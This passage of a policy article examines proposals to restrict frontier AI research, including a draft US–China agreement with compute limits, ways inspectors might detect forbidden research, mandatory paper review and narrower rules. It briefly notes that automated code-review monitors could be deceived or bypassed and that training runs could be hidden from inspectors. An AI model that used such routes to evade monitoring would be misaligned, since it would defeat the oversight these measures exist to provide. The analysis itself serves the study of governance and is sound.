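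China's openness may not last. AsiaOne cites a July Reuters report that Chinese officials had discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. For now, the two countries with the strongest AI developers both exempt published material from their export rules.

### The most ambitious proposal

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would go much further and restrict the research itself. It aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all intellectual tasks, until somebody knows how to build it safely. Scher and colleagues expect the same limits to reduce misuse. The United States and China would lead a coalition with its own inspectors, and the limits on chips and research would support each other.

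| Activity | Rule in the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned |
| Training between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Allowed |
| Keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, together | Only in monitored facilities |
| Research on better general training methods, distributed training, or AI chips and their manufacture | Monitored or banned |
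| Research for a particular use, such as medical diagnosis | Allowed |

These limits are strict. The ban begins at about a tenth of the estimated training compute of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Under optimistic assumptions about speed, sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one, so a small group with untracked chips could run experiments but would struggle to train a large model.

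Without limits on research, the training limit would not work for long. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train today. It would fit under the 10<sup>24</sup> limit after about four years if the compute needed falls threefold a year, and after two years if it falls tenfold a year. A single invention could also make this happen much sooner. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of seven. They also worry that approaches other than deep learning, today's dominant method, might need far less compute.

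Member countries would have to stop banned research within their borders and could not fund, teach or publish it. Each would need an agency to explain the rules to researchers, punish violations and provide a secure way to report banned results found by accident.

Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would sacrifice useful technology, give up America's lead in AI, and create powers that governments could abuse, and that no government is ready to sign it. Their case depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and they argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies these sacrifices. Someone who mainly fears attacks on software, which defenders can often repair, could reasonably find a worldwide ban on part of computer science disproportionate.

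### How inspectors might find forbidden research

Scher lists 28 ways to check whether a country is obeying limits on AI research. The list has four groups, each ordered by an informal judgement of benefits and drawbacks.

| What the measures deal with | Number | Ranked first | A main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | Research needs few chips and leaves few physical signs |
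| Organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors | 12 | AI systems that review all code | Somebody could deceive the reviewing system or keep code away from it |
| Known chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods | The check cannot reach hidden chips |
| The spread of models and methods | 3 | Preventing AI that can do AI research | Nobody can reliably set an upper bound on a model's abilities |

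Checks on training runs could expose secret research. A team could develop a method on a few hidden chips, but it would need many more to train a powerful model with it, and nearly all large clusters would be under inspection. Before a large run, inspectors would compare the code with methods that existed before the ban. An unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research, even if nobody had seen the research. An automated system could make the comparison without showing the company's code to foreign inspectors.

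Whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work seem the best hope of finding a project that uses only hidden chips. Scher points to the American financial regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than two billion dollars since 2010. The draft agreement adds asylum for informants and their families, and cancels any contract that forbids informants to speak.

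The agreement's surprise inspections look weaker. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only if the executive council had first agreed by consensus. The United States and China would both sit on that council, so either could apparently block an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand short-notice inspections that the inspected country cannot refuse, but no member has ever done so.

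A ban might work fairly well even if inspectors miss many violations, because most people and companies obey the law. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort spent on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If effort fell to a tenth and progress slowed in proportion, the compute needed would fall by about 10% a year instead of two thirds, and a hundredfold reduction would take 42 years instead of four. Progress would probably slow less, since the people who carried on might be the most able or have the best AI systems. Scher calls the guess speculative and is unsure overall how easily countries could verify a ban.

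Scher also co-wrote the draft agreement and the study of American law, so the three sources are not independent. The doubts about verification deserve some extra weight because they count against Scher's own proposal.

### How mandatory review of papers would work

Scher also proposes that organisations doing work close to the forbidden kind submit their results before publication, though this comes only eighth among the twelve measures for declared organisations. American courts require a licensing system for speech to have clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a judge and a government that bears the burden of proof. A review that met these conditions could work like this:

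1. Congress defines the restricted kinds of research and gives an agency the power to review them.
2. A laboratory registers its plan before the experiments begin, so that the agency can object while there is still no result to hide.
3. When the work is finished, the laboratory sends the paper and code to the agency through a secure channel and shows them to nobody else. Researchers who normally develop their code in public would have to stop doing so.
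4. An automated classifier clears papers that are plainly harmless and passes the others to expert reviewers.
5. By a fixed deadline, the reviewers approve the paper, ask for cuts or forbid publication. The agency has to justify any refusal.
6. The author can appeal to a court. If the refusal stands, the agency stores the result securely and reconsiders it later, as officials do with nuclear data.

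Suppose laboratories submit 10,000 papers a year and ten of them are dangerous. If the classifier catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 2% of the others, reviewers will have to read about 200 harmless papers along with the nine dangerous ones, and the tenth will be published for anyone to read. The agency would also build up a collection of the field's most dangerous results, which would be an attractive target for foreign spies.

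### Deciding which research is dangerous

Reviewers would often have to judge a method before anyone knew what uses it would have. Google researchers presented the Transformer in 2017 mainly as a better way to translate languages, and DeepSeek introduced GRPO in a paper about mathematics. A rule that exempts research for particular uses might have allowed both. The draft agreement's exemption excludes work that advances general abilities, but a reviewer in 2017 could hardly have known how general the Transformer would turn out to be.

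Scher and colleagues would let officials revise the categories as they learn more, which helps with future papers but not with those already published. Their better proposal is a list of approved methods for the medium-sized training runs that the agreement allows. An inspector would then only have to check whether a method is on the list, which is much easier than predicting where it might lead. The drawback is that harmless new methods would also have to wait for approval before anyone could use them in a monitored run.

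A list of this kind would do little to prevent misuse by people outside the system. If reviewers mistakenly clear a paper, inspectors can still keep its method out of large data centres, but they can't keep it from someone adapting a downloaded model on a few chips of their own.

### Research that nobody sees

Eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the innovations in Barnett's 2025 study of research compute, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find every server that has eight. Researchers could also move to a country that refuses to cooperate. The usual reply is that a secret team still needs a larger, more visible test to confirm its idea. This is a good reply for methods whose benefits appear only at large scale, but a poor one for methods that help small training runs, which a criminal group would want most.

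Governments might still notice if many leading researchers went missing. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that only a few hundred people may be critical to building the strongest models. Inspectors could interview these people regularly and track where they work. After the Cold War, an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research, and governments could make a similar offer to AI researchers who lose their jobs.

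All of this assumes that people do the research. Barnett expects limits on researchers to become "far less effective" if AI systems can replace them, since software is easy to copy and does not change employers or talk to journalists. Scher sees one advantage in such a shift, since intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Providers already screen requests for help with weapons and could also screen for forbidden AI research, but someone running a capable open-weight model on private chips would escape this screening.

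Chips that run only approved models would close this gap, but Scher notes that the nearest precedent, copy protection for films and music, has a poor record. Another suggestion is to limit computer code to 5% of a new model's training data, so that the model never becomes good at AI research. This would also make the model much less useful to ordinary programmers, and it would not affect the strong coding models that people have already downloaded.

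### Who would watch the inspectors?

A government that can read researchers' code, monitor their computers and forbid their papers could use these powers to target critics or favour a national company. Scher lists political repression and the suppression of legitimate research among the dangers. Well-meaning officials could also do harm by writing the rules badly.

Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This persuades only those who think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and to obey whoever builds it. Supporters of a law meant to prevent ordinary misuse cannot use this argument, and would have to show that the law prevents more harm than it makes possible.

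The draft also suggests narrow powers, control by several countries, and transparency. Those safeguards would help, but the draft undermines them by suggesting a secrecy rule that intelligence agencies use. Under that rule, nobody may pass on shared information without permission from the country that supplied it, potentially not even to oversight bodies. A researcher who thought a ban was unjustified might then be unable to find out why the agency had imposed it.

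### Narrower rules

Governments could also adopt more modest rules without waiting for an international agreement.

| Rule | Whom it would reach | Main legal difficulty in the United States | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of papers on a few named topics | Anyone in the country who works on them | It is still a prior restraint | Dangerous methods that nobody thought to name |
| Review as a condition of public funding | Universities and contractors | Policy favours open fundamental research | Research that companies pay for themselves |
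| Security duties for unpublished methods | Companies with large training runs | Congress would probably have to act | Developers that choose to publish |

A short list of restricted topics gives researchers fair warning and leaves most of the field alone. Cryptography has a mild precedent. In 1981, an academic panel recommended that authors voluntarily show their papers to the National Security Agency before publishing them. The best candidates today would be attacks on cryptography in use and methods designed to hide a large training run from inspectors. Both lead to harm more directly than a general improvement in training does, so a court might be more willing to accept a restriction. A rule against hiding training runs makes sense only if somebody is inspecting them, and hardly anyone is inspecting them at present.

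Funding conditions are easier to defend in court, because the government has more freedom over what it pays for than over what people may say. Some defence contracts already require approval before publication. But a university that accepts such a condition can lose the export exemption for that project, and many universities refuse these conditions. The larger problem is that companies do most of the expensive work on frontier models, so funding conditions would mainly restrict university researchers, who are the least able to build such models.

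A law could impose security duties on companies that already want to keep their methods secret, requiring them to limit who sees the details, record access to code and report thefts. The law wouldn't forbid publication, so it would avoid most of the free-speech problem, and it would protect the public from thefts that a company might not spend enough to prevent. It would need exceptions for whistleblowers and outside evaluators, or companies could use it to hide dangers. Even well-guarded methods would probably leak or be rediscovered in time, and the law wouldn't stop a company like DeepSeek, which publishes its methods and is beyond the reach of American law.
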